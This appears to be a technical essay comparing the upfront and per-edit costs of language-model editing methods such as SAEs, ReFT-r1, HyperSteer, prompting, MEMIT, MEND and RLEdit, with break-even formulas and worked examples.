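Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In the tests where SAEs did worse than other methods, including AxBench, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. SAEs have succeeded at tasks where the goal is to find the concept. For example, one project studied what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts), picked the latents that predicted engagement, and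 had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful.

Peng and colleagues also give a good reason why a flawed latent does less harm in discovery. Once a researcher has used it to form a hypothesis, they can label the data directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, whereas an operator who edits with a flawed latent gets a flawed edit.

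But the headline project can't share the cost of an editing dictionary, because its SAE was trained on text embeddings and not on the activations of a model that anyone wanted to edit. Peng and colleagues' other main example is more relevant. Researchers trained a similar dictionary on a model's own activations and used it to show that the model represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line that ended with that word. An operator might be able to edit with that dictionary too, but Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with a cheaper method for the rhyme example.

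Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in a dataset. Using the latents, they quickly saw that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But they thought they could plausibly have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations and poor data, and got results similar to those from SAEs with simple methods.

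In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks added that semantic search had been a good baseline in an auditing game, in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Another participant thought it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods without a large upfront cost.

The SAE did beat several cheap methods in the headline result, and these replies don't refute that. But they make it risky to assume that most of an editing dictionary's cost can be charged to discovery. Before relying on that assumption, a company should try search and simple classifiers on the same model.

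Marks also defends a use close to editing: removing a known but unwanted cue when nobody has data that isolate it. In one project, a classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The researchers could switch off the latents for gender without any examples labelled by gender. A steering vector would need such examples, so the next best method could take a lot of work for edits of this kind. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often for people willing to put real effort into creating data.

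Monitoring can justify an even smaller share of the dictionary's cost than discovery can. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including when it was disguised. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on types of prompt it had not seen in training. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A set of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new types of prompt.

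If a monitor needs an SAE, a tiny one may be enough. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes SAEs with 256 latents among its baselines for detecting when finetuning makes a model misaligned. Each SAE took a few seconds to train on one GPU.

### When the model is finetuned

Finetuning a model doesn't usually make its dictionary useless. Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to rebuild the activations of the chat version. This worsened the chat model's predictions almost as little as using SAEs trained on the chat version itself, although the base SAEs scored worse on a direct measure of reconstruction. They suspect that finetuning mostly changes the weight of existing concepts and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn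 knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 2B, where inserting a base SAE added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's.

The chat-specific concepts may be the ones an operator wants to edit. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested how well SAEs rebuild the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing a request. An SAE finetuned on chat data reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true direction, and the base SAE reached 0.86. At 0.86, about 26% of the rebuilt vector's squared length lies outside the true direction, compared with 4% at 0.98. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that transfer also depends on the model and on how its developer finetuned it.

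An operator can update an SAE by finetuning it briefly on the new model's activations. In an early test on Mistral 7B, researchers did this with 5 million tokens and got an SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million. Smith and colleagues compared finetuning with training from scratch for chat models, found little difference on their probing task, and recommend finetuning because it is easier. If the Mistral ratio held for the $6,170 dictionary, generating the activations and training on them would cost about $10. Relabelling the latents would cost $780, so the cost of an update depends almost entirely on whether the old labels are still right.

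A dictionary may fit a model less well after the model is trained further. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, put two small models through five rounds of training, each on text written by the previous version. They trained comparison copies for the same amount on real text. The original SAEs fitted the self-trained models worse and worse, and finetuning the SAEs repaired most of the damage to reconstruction. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, single latents still detected concepts less well than in the comparison model. A classifier that used all the latents did about as well as before, so the information was still there but spread across more latents.

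A simplified, linear SAE shows how this can happen. If the columns of $W$ are its directions, its reconstruction depends only on $WW^{T}$. Rotating the directions by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ gives $W' = WQ$, and

$$W'W'^{T} = WQQ^{T}W^{T} = WW^{T}.$$

The reconstruction is identical, but each latent is now a mixture of the old ones. With two latents and a 45-degree rotation, a concept that used to activate one latent at strength 1 now activates both at about 0.7. An operator who trusted the old label and turned up one latent would push the model towards two concepts at once.

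On Gemma 2 2B, finetuning the SAE largely repaired the single latents as well. The experiment was also harsher than a normal update, because the self-training used no human text and made the models much worse at predicting it. But Gupte and colleagues measured damage relative to the comparison models, so their figures exclude any damage that ordinary training does to a dictionary's fit.

The damage to reconstruction in Gemma was small at layer 5 and large at layer 19 of 26. This is awkward for editing because Arad and colleagues found the latents that promote particular words mainly in the last third of the model.

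### When a new model replaces the old one

An SAE trained on one model won't work directly on another with different activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) converted an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, using a learned linear map, plus an offset, between their activations. The converted SAE was clearly worse than one trained for the larger model, but it was a good starting point for further training. In a test on two Pythia models, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% fewer FLOPs than training from scratch, including the FLOPs used to learn the map. For small dictionaries, learning the map took more compute than it saved.

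These savings apply to training on activations already stored. In the worked example, the five training runs account for $1,950 of the $6,170, so the method would save between $585 and $975. It would save more if a shorter run also needed fewer activations.

Another option is a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary for a base model and its finetuned version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studies this type. The operator needs both models before training the crosscoder, so this option doesn't extend the life of an existing dictionary.

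A dictionary can stay useful long after the developer releases a newer model, because companies often keep older models in service. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also keep using them unchanged for years. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, were still working with Gemma 2 in 2026.

Suppose a company makes 20 new edits a month for two years and moves to a new version of its model every two months. It makes 480 edits on 12 versions. Using the costs from the worked example, the dictionary adds the following amounts:

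| What the company does at each new version | Total cost | Cost per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old dictionary | $6,170 | $13 |
| Updates the dictionary and keeps the labels | $6,280 | $13 |
| Updates the dictionary and labels it again | $14,860 | $31 |
| Trains a new dictionary | $74,040 | $154 |

The table counts only new edits, but existing edits may stop working when the model changes. A LoRA adapter or a steering vector fits one particular set of weights, so the operator may have to remake it. Chen and colleagues took steering vectors that change the language of a reply and converted them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The converted vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

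Each edit the company remakes adds one to $N$. This favors a dictionary that is cheap to update, because more edits share its cost. With LoRA, remaking an edit costs less than making it the first time, because the operator still has the training examples and only has to train and check again. Frequent releases probably favor prompts most, because the operator can usually give the new model the same text and only has to check that it still works.

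## Calculating the break-even number of edits

Under the total-cost formula, methods A and B break even when

$$F_A + N(e_A + m r_A) = F_B + N(e_B + m r_B),$$

and solving for $N$ gives

$$N^* = \frac{F_A - F_B}{(e_B + m r_B) - (e_A + m r_A)}.$$

If A has the larger upfront cost, the numerator is its extra upfront cost and the denominator is what it saves on each edit. The two methods break even only if that saving is positive. If the saving is zero, A's total cost stays higher by the same amount, and if it is negative, the gap grows with every edit. There is also no break-even number when A costs less both upfront and per edit, because its total cost is lower from the first edit.

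Any per-edit cost that both methods share drops out of the denominator. If both need the same search for a steering factor, an evaluator can leave the search out. When the two per-edit costs are close, a small error in either one changes the break-even number a lot. With an extra upfront cost of 900 GPU-hours and per-edit costs of 5 and 4 GPU-hours, the methods break even at 900 edits. If the second per-edit cost is really 4.5 GPU-hours, they break even at 1,800.

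### An SAE against ReFT-r1

We can compare ReFT-r1 with an SAE that has 131,072 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. By the earlier estimate, the SAE without any sweeps requires $1.2\times10^{20}$ FLOPs upfront if the model stops at layer 20 when it produces the activations, and $1.9\times10^{20}$ if it runs to the end.

For ReFT-r1, the appendices of Wu and colleagues give three epochs (passes over the training data) and an average of 118 tokens per example. Each token takes about four FLOPs per model parameter instead of the usual six, because the model's own weights stay frozen and need no gradients. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same ratio for LoRA, which uses about 67% of the compute of full finetuning. With 144 examples, one vector takes

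$$144 \times 118 \times 3 \times 4 \times (9\times10^{9}) \approx 1.84\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

A measurement by Sun and colleagues supports this estimation method. They report 666 trillion FLOPs per vector, which is consistent with using the smaller Gemma model and a ten-concept dataset with slightly longer examples. The same formula gives 616 trillion for that case, about 8% less.

An SAE edit needs no training, and both methods need a steering factor, so each SAE edit saves the full $1.84\times10^{15}$ FLOPs. Dividing the lower figure for upfront compute by this saving gives a break-even number of about 65,000 edits, and the higher figure gives about 100,000. For the 500 concepts in one AxBench task, the SAE would take about 130 times as much compute as ReFT-r1.

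If every edit uses a different latent, 65,000 edits would use half the dictionary. The share is higher for a smaller dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, which lowers the upfront compute to about $3.9\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, nearly all of it for producing activations. The break-even number is then about 21,000, more than the number of latents. With a million latents and 16 billion tokens, it is about 470,000, or 45% of the latents. An operator is unlikely to want that many edits from one dictionary, particularly when many of its labels describe punctuation or code syntax.

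### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the lower upfront cost and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| Base case | 65,000 |
| The model runs to its last layer to produce activations | 100,000 |
| The researchers train five SAEs and keep one | 160,000 |
| ReFT-r1 trains for ten epochs on 200-token examples | 12,000 |
| ReFT-r1 needs only half the examples | 130,000 |
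| Gradients stop at layer 20, so training takes three FLOPs instead of four | 87,000 |
| Each SAE edit takes 400 test replies and each ReFT-r1 edit takes 75 | 120,000 |
| Each SAE edit takes 400 test replies for each of three latents | never |

Guessing the training settings instead of looking them up would make the SAE's break-even number of edits more than five times too low. Most of the other changes move the result by a factor of two or less, but the search for a latent can remove the saving altogether. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 replies for every latent they selected. On the larger Gemma model, this takes about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, more than half the compute needed to train a ReFT-r1 vector. An operator who has to test three latents that thoroughly for each edit would use less compute by training the vector.

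The break-even number in dollars depends most on how long people are assumed to spend on each edit. The full SAE dictionary costs $6,170, including sweeps, storage and labels. A ReFT-r1 edit on this model costs about $0.016 more than an SAE edit ($0.006 for data and $0.010 for training), so the dictionary breaks even at about 385,000 edits, nearly three times its number of latents. If an engineer on $60 an hour spends one minute longer on each ReFT-r1 edit, the break-even number falls to about 6,100. If the SAE edit takes the extra minute instead, the dictionary never breaks even.

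An SAE makes the most economic sense when no language model can write the examples for an edit. Suppose a person has to write all 72 examples that contain the concept, at one minute each. Each ReFT-r1 edit then costs about $72 more than an SAE edit, and the dictionary recovers its upfront cost after 86 edits. This assumes that the dictionary has the right latent and that the operator can find it without examples, which is least certain for concepts so unusual that a language model can't write examples of them.

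### A hypernetwork breaks even sooner

The hypernetwork HyperSteer has a much smaller upfront cost than an SAE. Sun and colleagues measured how much training it needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten concepts from its own training set. For a training set of $c$ concepts, the compute per concept, in trillions of FLOPs, was close to

$$f(c) = 87.7 + 1521\,e^{-0.0034c}.$$

(Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not the per-edit cost.) At 16,000 concepts, the second term is nearly zero, so training takes about $1.4\times10^{18}$ FLOPs in total. An operator who would otherwise use 666 trillion FLOPs on each ReFT-r1 vector breaks even after about 2,100 edits. The real number is probably higher, because matching the loss on concepts from the training set doesn't guarantee good edits for new ones.

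In the strongest version of HyperSteer, the extra computation at each use can cancel this advantage. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports that the smaller Gemma model took 124 milliseconds to read a prompt with HyperSteer and 35 without it. Passing a 15-token description of the edit through the hypernetwork takes about $8\times10^{10}$ FLOPs per use. After roughly 8,500 uses of an edit, this adds up to the 666 trillion FLOPs that the operator saved by not training a vector. If every edit is used more than that, the hypernetwork never breaks even.

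### Break-even in uses: a prompt against a vector

Prompts and trained vectors both have almost no upfront cost, so the number of edits hardly affects the comparison between them. The number of times each edit is used does. With $P$ for the prompt and $V$ for the vector, the costs are equal at

$$m^* = \frac{e_V - e_P}{r_P - r_V}.$$

If the prompt is 60 tokens long, Gemma 2 9B takes about $1.1\times10^{12}$ FLOPs to process it at each use. Making the vector takes about $2.0\times10^{15}$ FLOPs more than making the prompt, including 70 test replies to choose the steering factor, and adding the vector to the activations takes almost no compute. The vector therefore breaks even after about 1,900 uses. *Beyond Steering Vector* prints prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for AxBench concepts, and several are nearly twice as long. With a 120-token prompt, the vector breaks even after about 940 uses.

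With caching, a short request needs only about $6\times10^{9}$ extra FLOPs, and the break-even number rises above 300,000 uses.

Providers' prices don't fall as far. *EnvOpt* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.02 if the tokens are cached. Customers can't add a vector to that model, but its prices suggest what an operator might pay for a comparable one. The vector costs about $0.039 more to make than the prompt, mostly because a judge has to score the test replies. At these prices, it breaks even after about 3,300 uses without caching and 33,000 with it. If the server finds the prompt in its cache 90% of the time, the average price is 19% of the full one, and the vector breaks even after about 17,000 uses.

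An evaluator should therefore give the break-even number for several cache-hit rates, as *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) does in a study of AI agents that first spend tokens agreeing on a shorter message format. The edit's position matters too, because a changing edit placed before a long system prompt forces the server to process the whole system prompt again. *EnvOpt* warns that such a change can cost more than it saves even when it shortens an agent's run.

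### Correcting for quality

These break-even numbers assume that the methods work equally well, but in AxBench they don't. At layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, the SAE scored 0.191 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. If an operator requires an average score of 0.6 and no better choice of latents gets the SAE there, the SAE is unsuitable even at 65,000 edits. The same problem affects the vector that breaks even with a prompt after 1,900 uses, because the prompt scored higher, at 1.075.

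When both methods sometimes meet the standard, the operator can compare the cost per successful edit. Attempting $N$ edits once each costs $F + Ne$. If a share $p$ of them succeed, each success costs

$$\frac{F + Ne}{pN} = \frac{F/N + e}{p}.$$

Only the successful edits incur the additional running cost $mr$. *SkillJuror* (2026) accounts for spending on AI agents the same way, dividing the total for all attempts by the number that pass.

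Setting the cost per success equal for two methods gives a corrected break-even number:

$$N^* = \frac{p_B F_A - p_A F_B}{p_A e_B - p_B e_A}.$$

In an invented example, method A needs 1,000 GPU-hours upfront and 2 per edit, while method B needs nothing upfront and 10 per edit. If both methods work equally well, A breaks even at 125 edits. If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 80%, A breaks even at about 235 attempted edits. If A's success rate is below 16% and B's is still 80%, A never breaks even, because each successful edit takes more GPU-hours with A than with B, even without counting the upfront hours.

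El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, made a break-even comparison for a "meta-agent", a language model that designs question-answering programs. The designed programs usually answered more questions correctly than the best program from a hand-made library, but they cost money to design and more to run. Their cost per correct answer fell below that of the hand-made program after about 15,000 questions on two of the four datasets, but never did on the other two. One of those two was a set of multilingual mathematics questions, on which the best design method raised accuracy from 38.4% to 53.5%. Even a large gain in quality may therefore not repay an upfront investment that also makes each use more expensive.

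### The limits of cost per successful edit

Operators usually retry failed edits, so the formula must include the cost of retries. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate $p$, because independent attempts take $1/p$ tries on average to succeed. Operators pay the upfront cost only once, so the cost per success is $F/N + e/p$. Dividing $F/N$ by $p$ as well would count the cost of the dictionary again for every retry.

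Repeated attempts at the same edit are not independent, though, and some edits are much harder than others. Suppose half the edits succeed on 90% of attempts and the other half on 10%. An edit then needs about 5.6 attempts on average, rather than the two implied by the average success rate of 50%. If a concept is missing from the dictionary, no number of attempts will succeed.

Erol and colleagues calculate the cost separately for each problem and allow a human expert to solve those that are too expensive for a model. An operator can likewise use method B for every edit that fails with method A. If B always works, the average cost of an edit, apart from the upfront cost, is $e_A + (1-p)e_B$, and the break-even number is

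$$N^* = \frac{F_A}{p\,e_B - e_A}.$$

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) has a cost model of the same form, for a setup in which people review only the cases that an automatic evaluation flags. By the formula, a dictionary is worth considering only if it works for more than a share $e_A/e_B$ of the wanted edits, which is 20% in the invented example. For the SAE and ReFT-r1, the break-even number doubles to 130,000 if half the edits have a usable latent and failed searches cost nothing.

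Many operators will stop after a few attempts. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, assumes a limit of four attempts and includes a cost of about $0.28 for a person to inspect each one (20 seconds at $50 an hour). If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, 24% of edits would still be unfinished after four. The limit reduces spending and successes by the same proportion, so the average cost per success doesn't change. The cost per success therefore has to be reported with the share of edits that never succeeded.

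The formula also uses one average cost for all attempts, but failed attempts may cost more than successful ones. In a comparison of AI coding agents, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. Searches for a missing latent could easily follow the same pattern, because the operator gives up only after trying every plausible candidate. An evaluator who estimates $e$ from successful edits alone would miss this difference.

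Even the ranking can depend on the definition of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested language models on business tasks, with 20 trials per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When only tasks completed in all 20 trials counted, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third and GPT-6 Astra rose to second. The stricter count is more appropriate for an edit that stops a model from giving dangerous medical advice than for one that adds a topic to a reply, where occasional failures are acceptable.

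### Drawing the costs

Two graphs show more than a single break-even number does. The first plots total cost against the number of edits, with one line for each method that meets the chosen standard. Each line starts at $F$ and rises by $e + mr$ per edit. Lines cross at the break-even numbers, and the lowest line at any point shows which method has the lowest total cost for that many edits. Both axes should be logarithmic because $N$ may range from one to a million. An SAE's line is then almost flat until its per-edit costs add up to its upfront cost, after which it climbs.

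A method that never reaches the standard shouldn't have a line. An SAE's line should stop where no latents match the remaining edits, or continue from there with the higher slope of the fallback method. If $F$ or $e$ is uncertain, a shaded band around the line shows the range of possible crossings.

The second graph plots quality against cost per edit for a fixed number of edits, $N$. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) recommends a similar plot for AI agents, so that developers can see which designs are on the frontier, meaning that no other design is both cheaper and more accurate. For editing methods, the evaluator should draw the graph for several values of $N$, because a method with a large upfront cost becomes cheaper per edit as $N$ grows.

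The table gives the break-even points for three methods at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, assuming 10,000 uses per edit and no caching. Compute is in FLOPs per edit.

| Method | AxBench score | 100 edits | 10,000 edits | 100,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-token prompt | 1.075 | $1.1\times10^{16}$ | $1.1\times10^{16}$ | $1.1\times10^{16}$ |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | $2.0\times10^{15}$ | $2.0\times10^{15}$ | $2.0\times10^{15}$ |
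| SAE latent | 0.191 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | $1.2\times10^{16}$ | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |

At 100 and 10,000 edits, the SAE scores lower and costs more than the other two methods, so operators have no reason to choose it. At 100,000 edits, it is on the frontier because it is the cheapest of the three, but it suits only operators who can accept a score of 0.191. The prompt and ReFT-r1 are on the frontier at all three edit counts, and the choice between them depends on how much the extra quality is worth.

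El and colleagues combine the two kinds of graph by plotting questions solved against money spent. Each line begins at the fixed cost of designing the program, and its slope is the number of correct answers per dollar. A better but more expensive program overtakes a cheap one only if its line is steeper. The same plot would work well for edits, with successful edits on the vertical axis.

### When the number of edits is unknown

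An operator often has to choose a method before knowing how many edits people will want. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis every day or buy a pair. The standard rule is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy.

For model editing, renting means paying for each edit with method B, and buying means investing in method A. If edits with A are free after the investment, the operator should pay per edit until the spending reaches $F$. If each edit with A still costs $e_A$, only the difference $e_B - e_A$ counts towards $F$, because the operator would have paid $e_A$ even with A. In both cases, the operator makes the first $N^*$ edits with B and invests in A if another edit is needed.

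This costs at most twice as much as the best choice in hindsight. The proof assumes that B has no upfront cost and leaves out running costs:

- If the final number of edits $N$ is at most $N^*$, the operator has used B throughout, which was the cheapest choice.
- If $N$ is larger, investing at the start would have cost $F + Ne_A$. The operator has paid this amount plus an extra $e_B - e_A$ on each of the first $N^*$ edits. By the definition of $N^*$, the extra comes to exactly $F$. The total is $2F + Ne_A$, which is at most twice $F + Ne_A$.

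No fixed rule can guarantee much less than twice the best cost, because demand might end immediately after the investment. A rule that randomizes when to invest can reduce the expected cost to about 1.58 times the best.

The guarantee is for the worst case, and an operator with even a rough forecast can do better. Suppose A costs 100 upfront and nothing per edit, while B costs 1 per edit. There is a 90% chance that people will want 10 edits and a 10% chance that they will want 1,000. Investing in A immediately costs 100, never investing costs 109 on average, and the ski-rental rule costs 29 on average. An operator who knows these odds should invest as soon as somebody asks for an eleventh edit, which costs 20 on average.

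Some of the rule's assumptions are doubtful for SAEs. The rule assumes that skis last the whole season, but a new model can make a dictionary obsolete before it breaks even. The operator should therefore carry the edit count over to a new model version only if they can update the dictionary cheaply. The rule also assumes that bought skis are as good as rented ones and that the skier never has to rent again. An SAE may make worse edits than the method it replaces, and the operator will still need that method for concepts missing from the dictionary.

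If training a dictionary is likely to become cheaper, it makes sense to wait longer than the rule suggests. A good free dictionary might also appear, and the operator's own investment would then be wasted. A company whose research budget covers part of the cost can invest sooner. Under the rule, an operator using ReFT-r1 would have to make about 385,000 edits before training the $6,170 dictionary, so in practice the rule means not training one for editing alone.

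### What a report should state

A published comparison can't know how many edits each reader will want. It can still give readers what they need to put their own number into the formula:

- **Upfront cost.** The report should list every item separately, including sweeps and failed runs, and say who paid, so that readers can remove the items they don't need.
- **Per-edit cost.** This includes every step from getting examples to the final check, with the number of test replies and the minutes that people spent. The cost of failed attempts needs its own line.
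- **Running cost.** The report should give the extra computation per use, the length of a typical request and the cache-hit rate. Readers can supply their own number of uses.
- **Success.** Readers need the standard an edit had to meet, the number of edits on the list, and how many met the standard, failed, or had no matching latent.
- **Units and prices.** FLOPs or accelerator-hours should appear next to the money, with the type of accelerator and the date of the prices.
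- **Break-even numbers.** Each should come with a range and with the assumption that changes it most. If there is no break-even number, the report should say so.

*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) is a good example to follow for the last item. It compares ways for AI agents to repair their plans after new information arrives. Some of these require preparation, such as building a graph of which decisions depend on which facts. The paper counts the full preparation cost over the four updates it tested, and says that such a short series doesn't establish a general break-even point.

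## Editing studies that report both kinds of cost

Few papers on model editing report both an upfront and a per-edit cost for the same method. For MEMIT, which writes facts into a model's weights, readers have to combine two papers to get both figures. Later work on trained editors and on steering usually reports one cost and enough detail to estimate the other.

### Why MEMIT needs statistics before the first edit

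MEMIT treats a layer's weight matrix as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is the layer's input for a subject such as Michael Jordan, and the value is an output that carries facts about him. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining left the original matrix $W_0$ as the best least-squares fit to the pairs it already stores. To add new pairs, they look for a matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old and new pairs together:

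$$\min_{\hat W}\ \sum_{\text{old}}\|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2 + \sum_{\text{new}}\|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2$$

The old keys and values are unknown, but the old values cancel out of the solution because $W_0$ already fits them. That leaves only $K_0K_0^T$ to estimate. It is the sum of every old key multiplied by its own transpose, and it measures how heavily existing memories use each direction. MEMIT runs Wikipedia text through the model, records the layer's inputs, and averages the product of each input and its transpose. Multiplying this average by a weight $\lambda$ (15,000 for GPT-J) gives the statistic $C_0$. A larger $\lambda$ protects existing facts better but makes new ones less likely to be stored.

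By default, the text sample is about 44 million tokens for each edited layer. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that processing this sample on one A6000 GPU takes about 6 hours per layer for GPT-J and 8 for Llama-2-7B. MEMIT edits six layers of GPT-J, so the operator waits about 36 hours before making the first edit.

In theory, MEMIT needs far fewer tokens than its default sample contains. It has to invert the matrix $C_0 + KK^T$, which has 16,384 rows and columns in GPT-J. Each key adds a matrix of rank one, so the sum has no inverse unless it includes at least 16,384 independent keys. A single edit supplies one key, so the other 16,383 must come from the text, which takes about 0.04% of the default sample.

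But an invertible matrix doesn't guarantee good edits. Gupta and colleagues tried several multiples of the minimum on CounterFact, a set of false statements that the edited model should adopt. The table gives their overall scores for batches of 256 edits. Each score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the edit works, how often it survives rephrasing, and how often facts about similar subjects stay the same.

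| Tokens per layer | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Twice the minimum | 90.1 | 71.5 |
| Ten times the minimum | 90.2 | 78.7 |
| 44 million | 90.2 | 77.6 |

Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the default. If the time falls in proportion, GPT-J would take about eight minutes instead of 36 hours.

The tests used separate batches of up to 1,024 edits. They did not include long sequences of batches, or check whether the smaller sample lets edits do more damage to the model's general abilities. The second omission matters because $C_0$ is there to protect what the model already knows.

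### The full cost of 10,000 MEMIT edits

Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J at 7.44 hours and left the statistics out. Adding the figures from Gupta and colleagues gives a fuller account:

| Item | Default sample | Ten times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics for six layers | 36 hours | 0.13 hours |
| Finding a vector for each fact | 6.54 hours | 6.54 hours |
| Updating the weights | 0.90 hours | 0.90 hours |
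| Total | 43.4 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Average per edit | 15.6 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

With the default sample, computing the statistics takes 83% of the total time even when 10,000 edits share them. For a single batch of 100 edits, the share would be at least 97%. Both teams used A6000 GPUs, but their software and settings may have differed, so the totals are estimates. Meng and colleagues computed the vectors one at a time and note that batching would be much faster, which would make the default statistics' share even larger.

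The same omission affects their comparison of four methods. ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, edits one fact at a time, and MEND is a hypernetwork. The scores are for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, which scored 22.4 before editing.

| Method | Time without setup | Score | Setup left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98 seconds | 23.1 | training the hypernetwork |
| Finetuning | 29 minutes | 67.6 | choosing the weight decay |
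| MEMIT | 7.44 hours | 85.8 | layer statistics |
| ROME | 12.29 hours | 50.3 | layer statistics |

MEND was the fastest by far, but it left the model almost unchanged. Finetuning took about 0.17 seconds per edit. MEMIT takes longer than finetuning both upfront and per edit, so it can never break even on time. The argument for MEMIT is quality. The finetuned model gave the new answers 99% of the time, but its text became so repetitive that Meng and colleagues call it a complete generation failure.

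### MEND and the cost of training an editor

MEND trains a network to improve the weight change that finetuning would make. For one token, the finetuning gradient of a weight matrix is the product $\delta u^T$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. The network takes only $u$ and $\delta$ as input, so for a $d \times d$ matrix it needs $2d$ inputs instead of the $d^2$ needed for the whole gradient. It returns altered versions of $u$ and $\delta$, whose product gives the new weight change.

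Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained MEND on a dataset of sample edits. Each example includes a rephrasing that should give the new answer and an unrelated input whose answer should not change. Training ran for up to 500,000 steps of ten edits each, and stopped early if the validation loss had not improved for 20,000 steps. Mitchell and colleagues say this takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. MEND then made single edits more reliably than finetuning did, succeeding on 88% of edits to GPT-J, compared with 80% for finetuning, and on 81% of edits to the smaller GPT-Neo, compared with 55%.

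MEND is much harder to justify by the time it saves. In the timings of Meng and colleagues, each MEND edit took 0.16 seconds less than a finetuning edit. If training took 12 hours, MEND would need about 270,000 edits to save that much time. Its edits become less reliable long before that. When Mitchell and colleagues applied several edits to a small model at once, success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023), which introduced a successor called MALMEN, notes that MEND was designed mainly for single edits and that the original version needed too much memory to edit large numbers of facts.

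Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an operator could, in theory, train one MEND editor for several base models, which would spread the upfront cost over the edits to all of them. They did not test this, and the later editors described below still need separate training for each model.

### Trained editors that survive thousands of edits

A hypernetwork like MEND learns from one fixed set of weights, but every edit changes those weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, say that such editors tend to fail after around 100 edits in a row. Their editor, RLEdit, trains on whole sequences of edits. It makes one edit after another, keeps checking the ten most recent, and updates the hypernetwork only at the end of the sequence. The training objective also penalises large weight changes. Without sequence training, the success rate on a set of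 question-answering edits to Llama 3 8B fell from 88.7% to 0.6%.

Li and colleagues include setup in their timings, which is rare. They made 8,000 edits in batches of 20 and divided the total time, including training a hypernetwork or computing layer statistics, by 8,000. The table gives the results for the question-answering edits, with success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Seconds per edit, with setup | Success rate |
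|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 0.22 | 89.4% |
| Finetuning | 0.34 | 17.1% |
| MEND | 0.97 | 0.0% |
| MEND, retrained every three batches | 5.93 | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 6.07 | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit (a successor to MEMIT) | 6.18 | 86.8% |

An average like this puts an upper limit on the break-even number, even though it doesn't separate the upfront cost from the per-edit cost. All 8,000 RLEdit edits took about 30 minutes, including training. Even if training took all 30 minutes, RLEdit would need at most about 290 edits to become faster overall than AlphaEdit. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of edits an SAE needs to break even with ReFT-r1. RLEdit's edits were also slightly better than AlphaEdit's.

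The averages also depend on the number of edits and the batch size, which may be why Li and colleagues report that RLEdit took 4% of the time of most rivals in one test and 1.14% of the time of MEMIT-style methods in another. Their MEMIT figure of 6.07 seconds per edit looks low. At that rate, 8,000 edits take 13.5 hours, but Gupta and colleagues needed 40 hours just to compute the statistics for a similar-sized model. The faster A100 GPU that Li and colleagues used probably explains part of the gap, and a smaller text sample might explain the rest.

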